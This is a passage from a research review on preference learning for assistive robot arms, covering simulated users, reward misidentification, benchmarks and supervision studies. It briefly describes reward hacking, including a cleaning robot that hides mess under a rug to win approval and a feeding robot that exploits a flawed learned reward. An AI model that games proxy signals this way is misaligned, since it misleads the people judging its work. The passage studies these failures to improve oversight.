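Only step 2 needs a person. In simulated walking and running tasks, 1,400 comparisons brought the robot to the same performance as training on the true reward. Lee, Smith and Abbeel also tried 700 and 400 comparisons. Manipulation needed far more, and they allowed 2,500 to 10,000 for tasks such as closing a drawer or opening a door, and 25,000 or 50,000 for opening a drawer and for a sweeping task. At 25 seconds per comparison, the figure used earlier for handovers, 1,400 comparisons would take almost ten hours and 50,000 about 350 hours.

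The handover with three settings needed only about 16 answers by the estimate in the theory section. The difference is partly that the handover robot started with features, and partly that PEBBLE has to learn the task as well as the preference from its labels. Most of those 50,000 answers are used to learn what opening a drawer is, which is the same for everybody. A robot that already knew how to open drawers could use its user's answers just to learn how she likes it done, which is the main reason to start from a pretrained model.

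PEBBLE needed fewer answers from people than from programmed users. People taught a simulated one-legged robot to do a backflip with 50 comparisons of one-second clips, and a four-legged one to wave a leg with 200. Each behaviour took at most an hour of human time. However, the people were Lee, Smith and Abbeel, who knew how the software worked, and there was no true reward to score these new behaviours against. One of their demonstrations supports the claim that good reward functions are hard to write by hand. With the standard reward for a walking task, the robot got a top score by walking on one leg, but after 200 human comparisons it walked on both.

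### Users programmed to make mistakes

A simulated user who always picks the clip with the higher reward is an unrealistically good teacher. Lee and colleagues therefore wrote six versions for *B-Pref*. One is always right, and each of the others has a single flaw or habit:

- It answers at random to a degree set by β, as in the choice model.
- It gives the wrong answer 10% of the time, however obvious the right one is.
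- It skips a pair if both clips are bad.
- It answers "equal" if the two rewards are close.
- It gives more weight to the end of a clip. In a clip of 25 steps, the first step counts 8% as much as the last.

PEBBLE and an older method both did fairly well when the answers were correct, including when the user skipped pairs or called them equal. On the harder walking task, skipping pairs and calling them equal worked better than strict answers, which agrees with the theory that an "about equal" button adds information. Both methods often did badly when some answers were wrong. Softening the labels, a common way to make a network less sensitive to errors, hardly helped.

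One likely reason is the choice model. With β = 1 and a reward gap of 5, it puts the probability of a wrong answer below 1%, but a user whose hand slips gets one pair in ten wrong whatever the gap. Each slip on an obvious pair therefore has a large effect on the network's training and distorts the learned reward. Users with a tremor make this kind of mistake, so their software needs a choice model that allows for slips on easy questions.

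Tests with programmed users can also hide how much effort the queries would take a person. On the four-legged walking task, the best query method chose the pairs whose answers were hardest to predict. Like volume removal, this method tends to pick near-ties, and the simulated user did call more of these pairs equal. A person, unlike the program, would have spent time and attention comparing two almost identical clips before giving up.

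*RIME* (2024), a method for learning from noisy comparisons, reuses definitions from *B-Pref*. The reward gap that the simulated user treats as "equal" grows with the robot's average reward, so the user becomes less discerning as the robot improves. This programming convenience makes it easier to compare tasks with different reward scales, but it is not a finding about people.

### Rewards that fit the answers and fail the task

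More answers do not always solve the problem. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) trained reward networks on 52,326 comparisons per task, which would take one person about 360 hours to answer. Two of their three tasks, feeding a person with a spoon and scratching an itch on a person's arm, come from a simulator for assistive robots. They produced trajectories by taking a robot that performed the task well and making it act at random some of the time. They then tested whether the network could predict answers about new trajectories of the same kind, and whether a robot that practised with the learned reward could do the task.

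| Simulated task | New answers predicted correctly | Success with the learned reward | Success with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In the feeding task, almost every trajectory approached the mouth from the front. Let d be the spoon's distance in front of the mouth in centimetres, with negative values behind it. The true reward is highest at d = 0 and falls as the spoon moves away in either direction. The network learned a reward closer to −d. The two rewards rank positions in front of the mouth in the same order and disagree only past it, where −d gives a spoon 10 cm behind the mouth a higher score than one at the lips. The robot therefore learned to move the spoon towards the back of the person's head and even behind it. It was following the learned reward,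 which gave this behaviour 277 points on average and proper feeding 124.

Tien and colleagues call this *reward misidentification*: the reward predicts new answers well but produces bad behaviour when a robot maximizes it. Practice makes the problem worse because the robot searches for whatever scores highest, and a faulty reward often gives its highest scores to situations that nobody compared. The dataset was also much less varied than its size suggests, because its 52,326 pairs are all the pairs that 324 trajectories can form. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) compares the problem to a video game in which the coin is always on the right and the program learns to run right instead of getting the coin.

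In separate feeding runs, Tien and colleagues hid the food from the robot while the programmed user's answers still depended on it. With the learned reward, the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food, and it succeeded 4% of the time, compared with 97.3% when it could observe the food. With the true reward, a robot that could not observe the food still succeeded 99% of the time, so the missing measurement did little harm to its ability to feed someone but prevented it from learning the goal of the task. The woman's face in the previous section posed the same difficulty, but the consequence is easier to see here.

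The scratching task failed even with more data, larger networks, perfect answers and every relevant measurement. A scratch requires contact at the right place, movement since the last contact, and limited force, and the network didn't learn to combine these conditions. Performance rose sharply once the experimenters added one feature that recorded whether a scratch had occurred. This is further evidence for starting from chosen features when labels are few.

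Wrong answers made the robot behave worse but were hard to detect. With some types of noisy user, the learned reward predicted new answers at least as well as with a perfect user, although the robot performed far worse. Skipping pairs was harmful here but sometimes helped in *B-Pref*, possibly because the questions were timed differently. Tien and colleagues collected all the comparisons before the robot practised, whereas a robot using PEBBLE keeps asking questions as it practises. If it began to move the spoon behind someone's head, later questions could include clips of that movement, and the user could reject it. Tien and colleagues consider repeated questioning promising but explored it only briefly. They also tried penalizing the robot for straying from familiar behaviour, but this made it perform worse.

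So even if the woman with the cup answers correctly, somebody must still watch what the robot does after learning from her answers, preferably in a simulator or at a distance before it comes near her face.

### Pretrained models and stated preferences

A vision-language-action model has already learned many household tasks, so stating the preference in its instructions might be enough. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested this in simulation in *LIBERO-PeRM*. Their benchmark has 312 tasks, such as putting a mug on a plate, each with a stated preference or none. The 37 individual preferences fall into three groups. *Motion* preferences concern the path, such as moving slowly or keeping away from the stove. *Skill* preferences concern technique, such as picking up a mug by its handle. *User-profile* preferences affect the choice of object, such as a red one or a dairy product. The model receives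 camera images and a line of text stating the task and any preference.

Li and colleagues report two scores. Success is the share of runs that complete the task. Satisfaction is the average rating of how well runs met the preference, where each run is rated 0, ¼, ¾ or 1 and failed runs count as 0. They ran six existing models, without further training, on the benchmark's 100 single-preference tasks. The table gives success and then satisfaction, in per cent.

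| Model | No preference (success only) | Motion | Skill | User profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π₀.₅ | 97.6 | 97.5 / 24.4 | 100 / 25.0 | 19.1 / 19.1 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 91.2 | 70.0 / 7.3 | 64.1 / 3.2 | 3.9 / 3.9 |
| GR00T-N1.6 | 88.3 | 90.0 / 20.7 | 76.9 / 11.5 | 9.8 / 9.8 |
| π₀-fast | 86.9 | 80.0 / 27.6 | 73.1 / 18.3 | 17.7 / 17.7 |
| UniVLA | 80.8 | 90.0 / 10.2 | 71.8 / 3.6 | 0 / 0 |
| SmolVLA | 60.0 | 16.7 / 4.2 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |

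π₀.₅ probably followed motion and skill preferences very rarely, although its satisfaction score for motion preferences was 24.4%. That score is exactly a quarter of the success rate, and the same is true of its skill score. The simplest explanation is that nearly every successful run was labelled ¼, and that a run can get this label by completing the task while ignoring the preference. This is an inference, because *LIBERO-PeRM* does not define what earns a ¼. Other models scored well below a quarter of their success rate, so some of their successful runs must have received 0. The reported satisfaction of π₀.₅ over all preferences, 37.9%, is higher than its score in any of the three groups, so it cannot be an average of them and the separate scores are safer to use.

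Li and colleagues fine-tuned π₀.₅ on demonstrations that followed the preferences, using a method that adds a small number of trainable weights to the model. This raised satisfaction over all preferences substantially, to 82.5%, with 85.0% success. When they rearranged the scene but kept the same task and preference, satisfaction fell to 28.4% and success to 37.5%. Among successful runs, the average satisfaction label fell only from 0.97 to 0.76, so the main problem was that the robot often failed at the task itself.

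The order of training mattered too. A model trained on ordinary tasks first and on preferences afterwards completed only 52.3% of tasks without a preference. One trained on both together completed 91.0%, although it did worse on motion preferences than a model trained on preferences alone. A robot that leaves the factory with general skills and then adapts to its owner is trained in the same order as the first model. Its maker would probably have to mix ordinary tasks into the later training, or the robot might get worse at them as it learns its owner's preferences.

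The benchmark averages more than 100 demonstrations per task, far more than one user could provide. Software generated them from one human demonstration of each new skill. Li and colleagues estimate that adding a preference that applies to about five tasks takes 20 minutes of manual work, and the rest is automatic. That could suit an assistive robot if an engineer or carer did the work and the user only described what she wanted. It would also require a simulator that resembles her home and a preference that software can measure. With the total number of demonstrations fixed, using more room layouts helped more than repeating the same few, so a good simulation should vary the room layout.

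Users often want more than one thing, and their wishes can conflict. After learning two preferences separately, the model completed the task and satisfied both preferences in 25% of tests. When a preference conflicted with the task itself, the model followed the task in 33.3% of runs, the preference in 29.2%, and neither in 37.5%. Li and colleagues did not test whether a model can detect such conflicts or ask about them. If a carer tells the robot to hurry and the user tells it to slow down, asking is probably the most useful thing it could do.

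*LIBERO-PeRM* therefore tests whether a robot can carry out a preference stated in words, not whether it can infer one from comparisons, corrections or past behaviour. It comes closest to testing inference with prompts that only hint at the preference, for instance by mentioning that a mug has just come out of the microwave and is too hot to hold by its body. On these prompts, the model trained only on preferences reached 42.6% satisfaction, and the one trained on a mixture reached 70.1%.

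A robot can use some personal information without retraining its model. In *Bring My Cup! Personalizing Vision-Language-Action Models with Visual Attentive Prompting*, Lee, Mo and Han (2026) show a robot which cup is "my cup" with about five photographs. An object detector finds every cup in view, and the software matches each photograph to the cup it most resembles. It then tints the cup with the most matches red in the robot's camera image, changes "my cup" to "the red cup" in the instruction, and tracks the cup as it moves. In simulation and on a real tabletop arm, this method picked the right object more often than unmodified models did.

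A carer could take five photographs in a minute, so this is one of the easiest forms of personalization. But the photographs only show the robot which cup to bring, not how to hand it over. If the detector finds no cup, the software passes on the image without the tint, so the robot may continue with nothing to mark which cup is hers. For someone who can't easily send back the wrong cup, it would be better if the robot asked which one to bring.

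### Borrowing from other users and other tasks

Data from earlier users can reduce the number of questions the robot needs to ask a new one. The simplest way is to base the prior on earlier users' preferences. In the example with two candidate preferences, suppose 90% of earlier users wanted distance and 10% wanted speed. The robot's initial uncertainty about a new user falls from 1 bit to 0.47 bits, so on average it has less than half as much left to learn.

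The borrowed prior that produces this saving also makes the robot slower to learn what unusual users want. With an even prior, one answer in favour of handover A raised the probability of "wants speed" to 0.77. With the borrowed prior, the same answer raises it only to 0.27, a second to 0.54 and a third to 0.80. A user who wants speed must therefore answer three times to reach about the same probability as one answer gave with the even prior. If no earlier user shared her preference and the robot gives it a probability of zero, no number of answers will raise that probability. A designer can limit these problems by always leaving some probability for preferences that nobody has yet expressed.

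*Few-shot preference learning* applies the same idea to neural networks. The software first trains a reward network on comparisons from many earlier tasks or people, then adjusts it with a few answers from the new user. This works well if the new preference resembles the earlier ones, but it is riskier for people with rare impairments, who are likely to be missing from the earlier data and may also find it hardest to give many corrections.

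Borrowing from earlier users can also mislead a robot when preferences occur together. If every earlier user who wanted the cup low also wanted it slow, a robot can't tell from their data which of the two a new user means. In a similar case, Li and colleagues trained a model on one preference alone and on that preference combined with a second, then asked for the second alone. The model completed the task in 37.5% of tests and never satisfied the preference. When they asked for a familiar preference in a new task and a new layout, the model completed the task and satisfied the preference much less often than in familiar conditions. Even data from the same user may therefore be of limited help when she moves from drinking to eating, and a robot should check with her before assuming that a preference carries over.

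### What a simulated user cannot show

Like the human in an assistance game, a simulated user has a complete reward function before the first question, but a new owner of a robot arm may not have one. The program also reads the robot's exact state, so these tests leave out the limits of sight and memory that make comparisons harder for a person.

Tests with simulated users can also be circular. If the simulated user draws its answers from the Bradley–Terry model and the robot learns with the same model, the test mainly checks that the software calculates correctly. *B-Pref* reduces this problem by adding errors that the learning software does not account for, but it adds them one at a time and at a constant rate. In a tired person, several kinds of error may appear together and get worse as the session goes on. Programmers could simulate this, but they would first need to know how quickly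 real users tire and which mistakes they make.

These simulations include almost no supervision of the robot, because the programmed users only respond to the software's queries. When the simulated robot moved its spoon behind the person's head, the simulated user could not shout, push the arm away or refuse the next mouthful. Studies with people are needed to test whether a real person would notice in time and be able to stop the arm.

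## Laboratory studies: people teaching a robot what they prefer

When researchers replace the simulated user with a person, they no longer have a true reward function to check the robot against. They can tell participants what to teach, which gives them a known target to check against, but not one the participants chose. Or they can let participants teach what they like and ask them afterwards how it went, but then they have no known target. This choice strongly affects what a laboratory study shows about preferences.

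### Ranking

The usual model treats a ranking of three trajectories as two choices, first the best of the three and then the better of the remaining two. Three trajectories have six possible orders, so one ranking provides at most 2.6 bits of information.

Choosing these queries by information gain can hide the robot's progress from the user. *Improving through Interaction* (Dennler, Shi and colleagues, 2025) explains this geometrically. The most informative query contains trajectories that differ a lot but earn equal rewards under the robot's current estimate. Suppose speed and closeness each range from −1 to 1, and the robot has correctly learned that the woman with the cup gives both a weight of 1. Her favourite handover, quick and close, scores 2. The most informative pair is now a quick handover that stops far away and a slow one that comes close. Both score 0, so she sees two mediocre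 handovers and no sign that the robot has learned anything from her, even though its estimate is right.

CMA-ES (covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy), an older optimization method, does show visible progress. It samples candidate trajectories around a current best guess and shows the user a few to rank. After each ranking, it moves the best guess towards the trajectories she ranked highly and samples more widely in directions that seem promising. But trajectories sampled from the same small region look alike, so people rank them less reliably.

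Dennler and colleagues combined the two ideas in CMA-ES-IG, where IG stands for information gain:

1. The software draws many candidates from the cloud.
2. It sorts them into groups of similar trajectories, one group for each option the user will see, and shows her the centre of each group.
3. She ranks the options.
4. The software moves and reshapes the cloud as CMA-ES does, and updates its belief about her weights by Bayes' rule.

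CMA-ES-IG spreads out the options instead of calculating information gain, despite its name. This serves the half of the information-gain formula that favours questions the user can answer easily, but leaves out the half that favours options the robot considers equally good. With 32 features, CMA-ES-IG chose a query in about 5 milliseconds, while the full information-gain calculation took more than 6 seconds.

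In simulation, 100 programmed users each ranked four trajectories 30 times. *Alignment* measures how closely the direction of the learned weights matches that of the true weights, with 1 for a perfect match. *Quality* is the average true reward of the trajectories the user saw. Both figures are averages over the whole session, so they favour methods that do well early.

| Features | Alignment: information gain | Alignment: CMA-ES | Alignment: CMA-ES-IG | Quality: information gain | Quality: CMA-ES | Quality: CMA-ES-IG |
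|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.928 | 0.908 | 0.882 | 0.00 | 0.74 | 0.82 |
| 8 | 0.849 | 0.847 | 0.810 | 0.00 | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| 16 | 0.606 | 0.692 | 0.718 | 0.00 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| 32 | 0.374 | 0.457 | 0.517 | 0.00 | 0.45 | 0.53 |

The information-gain queries had zero quality at every number of features, as expected from the geometry. The robot still learned more from them than from CMA-ES-IG with 4 or 8 features, but less with 16 or 32. An assistive robot with a short list of hand-picked features would therefore learn more accurately from information gain, but it would show its user poor movements. The simulated users ranked trajectories according to the same choice model that the learning software assumed, so results with real people may differ.

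The three methods performed more similarly in four simulated design tasks with four features each, such as choosing a robot's face or driving style. Dennler and colleagues conclude that CMA-ES-IG was never more than 0.03 worse than the others. But their figures for choosing a robot's voice are inconsistent, and in one set CMA-ES-IG is 0.05 behind information gain in alignment.

They then asked 14 university students, aged 19 to 32, to teach two real robots. A robot arm handed over a marker, a cup and a spoon, and a small tabletop robot called Blossom made happy, sad and angry gestures. Each student used all three methods on both robots without knowing the methods' names. For each query, the student clicked on boxes to watch three movements, then dragged the boxes into order. A "Favorite" box held one earlier movement. The researchers had added it after people in a pilot study needed a way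 to refer back to what they had seen. A button showed the movement the robot currently predicted the student would like best.

| Method | "The robot adapted" | "Easy to use" | Overall preference (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CMA-ES-IG | 5.18 | 5.50 | 1.48 |
| CMA-ES | 4.69 | 4.87 | 0.89 |
| Information gain | 4.48 | 5.13 | 0.63 |

The students clearly preferred CMA-ES-IG overall. They also found it easier to use than plain CMA-ES, but its lead over information gain on ease of use was not statistically significant. The first two columns are averages of questionnaire answers. Dennler and colleagues describe the answer scale as having nine points in one place and seven in another. They pooled the results for the two robots because the sample was small.

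The researchers had no true preferences to check the learned ones against. The handovers had four learned features and the gestures six, and information gain was the most accurate method in the first simulation with about that many features, so it may have learned the students' preferences best even though they liked it least. The questionnaire could not reveal this, because it asked whether the robot had changed and become more competent, and information-gain queries hide the robot's progress. The researchers could have partly checked the methods' accuracy by holding back some questions and measuring how well each method predicted the answers, as Bıyık and colleagues did with mini-golf.

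Visible progress gives someone supervising a robot a reason to continue and shows her when she can stop. But it could also mislead her, because CMA-ES-IG searches near its current best guess. If it settles early on a tolerable handover, it may never show her a very different one that she would have liked more.

The software scaled every handover to 9 seconds, so the students spent at least 27 seconds watching handovers for each ranking. The scaling also meant that they could express a preference about the speed of the final approach but not about how long the whole handover took, which was half of the woman's preference in the first example.

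A slider can give the robot more information from each comparison without adding more movements to watch. In *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback* (Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues, 2021), the user moves a slider towards the better of two trajectories, pushing it further when her preference is stronger. From a plain choice of A over B, the robot learns only that the reward R(A) is greater than R(B). If she moves the slider halfway towards A, the robot also learns that the gap is half as large as the one that would make her push it all the way, which rules out many more candidate reward weights. People differ in how readily they push a slider to the end, so the robot has to estimate that tendency too. Two user studies with a robot serving drinks suggested that it learned more effectively from the slider than from plain choices.

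### Physical correction

Rankings interrupt the task, but a person can correct a robot while it works. Many robot arms already yield to a push because their controllers act like a spring attached to the planned path. The arm gives way when the woman presses it down and rises again when she lets go, so if she wants the cup lower, she has to press every time. In *Physical Interaction as Communication*, Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021) treated the push as evidence of her preference, expanding a method Bajcsy and colleagues first published in 2017.

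The software first estimates the path she would have liked. It bends the planned path in the direction of her push, keeping both ends fixed and the curve smooth. It then compares the features of the bent path ξ_H with those of the planned path ξ_R and adjusts the weights:

w_new = w_old + α(Φ(ξ_H) − Φ(ξ_R)),

where α sets how much the robot learns from one push. Finally, it plans the rest of the movement with the new weights.

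Suppose her push reduces the path's height feature by 0.4 but also tips the cup, raising the tilt feature by 0.1. With α = 0.5, the weight on height falls by 0.2 and the weight on tilt rises by 0.05. The robot now carries the cup lower, as she wanted, but it also penalizes tilting slightly less, which she didn't intend. Losey and colleagues therefore added a second rule that updates only the weight on the feature that the push changed most. In this example, the robot changes only the weight on height. If she wants the cup both lower and closer, the robot learns only one of the two at each moment, although it can learn the other as she keeps pushing. Under this rule, the robot also always attributes the push to a feature on its list. With the later method of Bobu and colleagues, described in the theory section, the robot can instead conclude that the push was about something it does not measure.

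Because the robot learns weights and not just a new path, one correction can improve the rest of the movement. If someone pushes the arm away from one obstacle, the arm also stays further from the next. To do this in real time, the software keeps one best estimate of the weights instead of a probability for every candidate, and it never chooses a movement in order to learn something. Losey and colleagues found that, in simulation, this simplified method performed almost as well as a much slower, more complete calculation.

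They also ran two studies in which people corrected a robot arm by hand. The arm started each task with the wrong objective, and participants had to intervene partway through so that it would do the rest correctly. They managed to teach it and preferred a robot that learned from their pushes. The second study compared learning about all features at once with learning about one at a time. Because these tasks had a correct outcome, the researchers could score the robot's performance instead of relying on questionnaires alone. This is firmer evidence that the teaching method works than Dennler and colleagues could obtain, but weaker evidence about personal preference, because the participants were steering towards a set goal.

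If nobody pushes the robot, the two paths are identical and the weights do not change. The method therefore relies on people to correct whatever bothers them. The next section covers how reliably they do so.

The basic method also interprets each push separately, although several pushes may make sense only together. The woman might push the arm away from her face, find that the cup is now too high, and press it down. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (2021) infers the weights from the whole series. In 2023, Mehta and Losey combined corrections, demonstrations and comparisons in one framework. This is attractive for assistive robots because a user could answer questions on days when she is too tired to push. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (2026), which cites this line of work, also treats changes that people make to the robot's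 surroundings as a form of correction.

### Requests in words

Speaking doesn't require reach or strength, but words like "more gently" give a direction without an amount. The *LIBERO-PeRM* tests showed that most models that take instructions directly handle such words poorly. In *TacStyle* (Robledo, Torres Galaz and colleagues, 2026), one network learns to perform the task in a range of styles, and a language model only has to choose a point in that range.

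The first network assigns each demonstration a single number, z. Training penalizes the network unless the difference between two values of z is proportional to the difference between the corresponding movements. The second part is GPT-4o mini, an ordinary language model. It receives the lowest and highest values of z with a description of each, such as "wipe softly" and "wipe firmly", as well as the current value and the user's request. It outputs a new value, and the robot moves accordingly.

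If z runs from 0 for gentle to 1 for firm and is now 0.8, "a bit more gently" might lower it to 0.65. The language model's written instructions set the step at 10–20% of the range for "slightly" and 30–40% for "much". Crossing the whole range in small steps would therefore take five to ten requests. Someone with sensitive skin who notices a 3% change would overshoot each time. The robot could learn what "a bit" means to her from her next remark, but TacStyle doesn't do this.

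Robledo and colleagues tested TacStyle on a simulated arm that wiped a table and a real one that folded a T-shirt with a human operator holding the other side. They used 30 demonstrations for wiping and 15 for folding. TacStyle needed descriptions of only the two extreme styles, and it matched the requested style more closely than models that took the words as direct input, unless those models had descriptions of every style in the training data. Starting from the tightest fold, the researchers asked five times for a fold "a bit more loosely than before", and the folds loosened step by step. The comparison models soon settled on one tightness, which was similar whether the request was for looser or tighter folds.

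No users took part in these tests. Another language model wrote the requests, which Robledo and colleagues list as a limitation because real people may be vaguer. A later section describes feedback that people with paralysis gave in their own words. TacStyle also handles only one dimension of style at a time, so it cannot follow "firmly but slowly". The researchers scored it by the position of the robot's hand, although pressure is what matters to a person whose arm the robot is wiping.

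Some requests don't specify which task the robot should do. If a user says "help me with the laundry", she might want it to fetch the detergent, pick up a sock or clear the top of the dryer. In *PARAssist* (Aliasghari and Nejat, 2026), the robot infers which kinds of task the user prefers to hand over from what she does herself and what she asks it to do.

A vision-language model, which interprets images as well as text, rates each task on 15 physical and mental demands, such as bending, grip strength and memory. A simple statistical model then learns which demands distinguish the tasks the user delegates from those she does alone. When she makes an ambiguous request, the software lists up to ten possible tasks, scores each for relevance to the situation and for her preference, and multiplies the two scores. For example, if picking up a sock scores 0.6 for relevance and 0.9 for preference,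 the result is 0.54. That ranks it above a more relevant task that she usually does herself, which scores 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27. The robot then offers its best suggestions as questions, and she makes the final choice.

This method gets scarce labels from everyday behaviour, with no extra effort from the user. It also requires a camera and microphone to record her at home, and the robot may misread why she does something herself. A woman who bends down to pick up her own socks may be following her physiotherapist's advice, or may not have thought to ask for help. The model uses only the last seven days of data, so it can adapt if the user's condition changes.

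Aliasghari and Nejat tested it on videos of a person at home in three scenarios. The person asked for help only with tasks that involved reaching high in one scenario, bending down in another and lifting something heavy in the third. Each time, the person made eight clear requests and then the ambiguous one about laundry. They ran each scenario ten times. At least one of the top two suggestions was useful and matched the person's pattern in 9 of the 10 reaching runs and all of the bending and lifting runs. Without the preference score, neither suggestion involved reaching high in 7 of 10 runs, and neither involved heavy lifting in 6 of 10. However, generating the suggestions took about a minute on average, and reducing this to just over 20 seconds made the results somewhat worse.

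The researchers also tried the system on a real robot that assisted a university receptionist, but members of their own group played the receptionist, the students and the instructor. They made each pattern of requests perfectly consistent, but a real user's requests would be messier. The results so far show that the software can find a clear pattern and apply it. They don't show that anyone would welcome its suggestions, and the researchers plan to run user studies.

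### Whether following preferences helps

All these methods assume that people are better off when the robot follows their preferences. Canal, Torras and Alenyà (2021) tested this assumption in *Are Preferences Useful for Better Assistance?*. They let 30 participants choose their preferences from a questionnaire, so the robot did not have to learn them.

Robot arms brought an empty spoon to each participant's mouth, fitted a shoe and helped with a jacket. Before each task, the participant chose how fast the robot should move, how often it should speak, and one setting specific to the task, such as how close the spoon should come. The robot then performed the task twice. In two of the three tasks, it followed these choices in one run and deliberately different ones in the other. In the third, it ignored them in both runs. Participants had to say which run had used their preferences, or that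 they weren't sure.

Participants were right 72% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing among three answers. They did best with the shoe, at 80%, and worst with the spoon, at 67%. They most often misjudged the case in which the robot ignored their preferences in both runs, because some people picked a run anyway. A user may therefore believe a robot is following her wishes when it isn't, which matters if she is supposed to notice its errors.

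Canal and colleagues also report that the interaction was more pleasant when the robot used the participants' preferences, with an average score of 4.02 out of 5 compared with 3.27 when it did not. The difference was statistically significant for the shoe, the jacket and all tasks combined, but apparently not for feeding. This evidence is weaker than it appears because participants rated their agreement with the statement that the interaction was more pleasant when the robot was using their preferences, rather than rating each run. The statement is leading, and participants had to guess which run it referred to.

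The comparison was also an easy one, because a robot that follows someone's choices ought to be more pleasant than one that deliberately does something different. The study did not test whether following those choices is also better than a sensible default, such as a medium speed and distance for everyone. If the default does nearly as well, a few minutes of questions may not be worth the user's effort.

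### Healthy volunteers

Canal and colleagues recruited healthy adults aged 20 to 39, most of them men, through their university. They argue that their robot was too immature for people who depend on care, and that an experiment in a care home might cause stress or raise false hopes. They also argue that if people who can easily avoid an unpleasant robot reject it, dependent people would probably reject it too.

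This last argument is reasonable, and healthy volunteers are useful for ruling out bad methods. If students can't tell two handovers apart, a tired user with poor eyesight is unlikely to manage it. But a method that works with students may still fail with the people who need the robot. A student can lean forward when the cup stops short and pull back when it comes too close, often without noticing, so she may give distance little weight even though it would matter a lot to a woman with a weak shoulder.

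Comparisons between methods probably carry over to disabled users better than the scores themselves, since each participant served as her own control in the studies by Dennler and by Canal. The ranking of the methods could still change. The students preferred to see the robot improve as they taught it, but someone who can answer only five questions before she tires might prefer the method that learns most from five answers. The interface was also tested on people who find it easy to drag boxes with a mouse. Dennler and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest further work with eye trackers, voice commands and devices controlled by sipping and puffing on a tube.

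It is also unclear how far volunteers have real preferences about help they don't need. Canal and colleagues let participants pretend to have an injured foot or arm when choosing the settings for the shoe and the jacket, so some of the preferences were guesses about what an injured person would want. Students' preferences about how a robot hands them a cup are at least their own, but they form them during a single experiment and don't have to take the cup that way every day afterwards.

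## Laboratory studies: how reliably people supervise robots

A robot that learns from corrections depends on its user to notice mistakes and step in. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei et al., 2016) illustrates the general difficulty with a robot that cleans an office. The robot should be judged by how happy the user would be after inspecting the result for a few hours. That takes too long to do for every training run, so engineers rely on quicker signals, such as whether the user seems happy on seeing the office or whether any dirt is visible on the floor. A robot can do well on these signals by hiding the mess under a rug. For a robot that hands a woman a cup, the slow measure might be whether she drinks enough and has less shoulder pain after a month, while the quick signal is whether she took the cup without pushing the robot's arm away.

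The 2016 paper suggests giving the robot the time-consuming judgement only occasionally and having it learn which easily obtained signals predict that judgement. The robot could also request a judgement when it would learn most from one. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) trained simulated robots with human feedback on less than 1% of their behaviour. Contractors compared clips of one or two seconds and took three to five seconds per answer, so each task took between half an hour and five hours of their time. The software trained several reward networks and requested comparisons of the pairs for which the networks' predictions differed most. Choosing pairs by this measure of uncertainty made the results worse in some tasks.

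Christiano and colleagues assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, to allow for slips on easy questions. This still treats mistakes as random. If people make more mistakes in one situation than in another, extra answers won't cancel them out, and the robot will learn the mistakes as if they were preferences.

### Supervising a good robot and a poor one

*Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (Wang, Wang et al., 2025) tested whether people supervise good and poor robots differently. The 60 participants came from a university community and had an average age of 28. A robot arm placed coloured shapes into matching holes 64 times, and the participant pushed it towards the correct hole whenever they thought it necessary. The researchers told participants that the robot was learning from them and that they would earn more if it succeeded more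 often. In reality, the robot followed a script and everyone received the maximum payment.

Half of the participants supervised a poor robot, which would have succeeded in 25% of trials without help, and the other half supervised a good one, which would have succeeded in 75%. In half of its intended failures, the robot headed for a hole of the wrong colour, and in the rest it missed the holes. The robot also moved in one of three ways. *Predictable* movements took a short, efficient route. *Legible* movements exaggerated their direction so that an observer could tell early where the arm was going. *Illegible* movements started towards the wrong places. Each of the six combinations had ten participants.

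Wang and colleagues report that people withheld 11.3% of the corrections the poor robot needed and 2.8% of those the good robot needed. People also needlessly corrected 9.8% of the good robot's intended successes and 2.0% of the poor robot's. Wang and colleagues had expected the opposite, that people would trust the good robot too much and miss its failures, and would distrust the poor one and correct it needlessly. They suggest that people hold a good robot to a high standard and give a poor one the benefit of the doubt.

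However, the published rates contradict one another. The poor robot had 48 intended failures and 16 intended successes. If people missed 11.3% of the failures, they left about five failures and almost 16 successes uncorrected, so about 26% of uncorrected trials were failures. The paper reports 4.1%. The rates are much more consistent if the researchers swapped the denominators, dividing by uncorrected trials where they meant to divide by intended failures, and vice versa. The total number of corrections also supports this explanation, since thirty people corrected the poor robot 1,411 times, or about 47 times each, while the published rates imply only 43.

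| Measure | Poor robot, as published | Good robot, as published | Poor robot, if swapped | Good robot, if swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needed corrections that people withheld | 11.3% | 2.8% | 4.1% | 7.1% |
| Intended successes that people corrected | 2.0% | 9.8% | about 6% | about 6% |
| Uncorrected trials that were failures | 4.1% | 7.1% | 11.3% | 2.8% |

If the denominators were swapped, the surprising result disappears. People would have missed more of the good robot's failures, as Wang and colleagues originally expected, and corrected both robots needlessly about equally often. Even the difference in missed failures was no longer significant once they excluded the first eight trials. Until somebody checks the original data, the study is weak evidence about which robot people supervise better. Under either reading, attentive adults missed between 3% and 11% of the corrections a robot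 needed, even though they had nothing else to do and a financial reason to get it right.

The timing results don't depend on these rates. When the movements were legible, people corrected the good robot with 16% of its path left, on average, and the poor robot with 4% left. The gap was similar for predictable movements. If the cup travels 80 cm, these averages correspond to stopping the good robot 13 cm before the end and the poor one 3.5 cm before. A user who gives a poor robot the benefit of the doubt may therefore correct it only when the cup has almost reached her. The statistical tests treated all 1,950 corrections as independent, although they came from only 60 people, so these differences are less certain than the published significance levels suggest.

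Legible movement did not significantly improve people's ability to predict whether the robot would succeed, but with ten people in each group, the study could have missed a modest benefit. Knowing where the arm is going helps only if the person knows where it should go. The participants knew that red shapes belonged in red holes, but a new user may still be deciding where she wants the cup.

Wang and colleagues also tested the assumption that people balance effort against precision when they correct a robot. They report that greater effort went with greater precision, but the six correlations were weak, ranging from 0.01 to 0.18, with four below 0.1. A robot therefore shouldn't infer much about what a person meant from how hard she pushed, even if she has full strength in her arms.

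### When silence counts as approval

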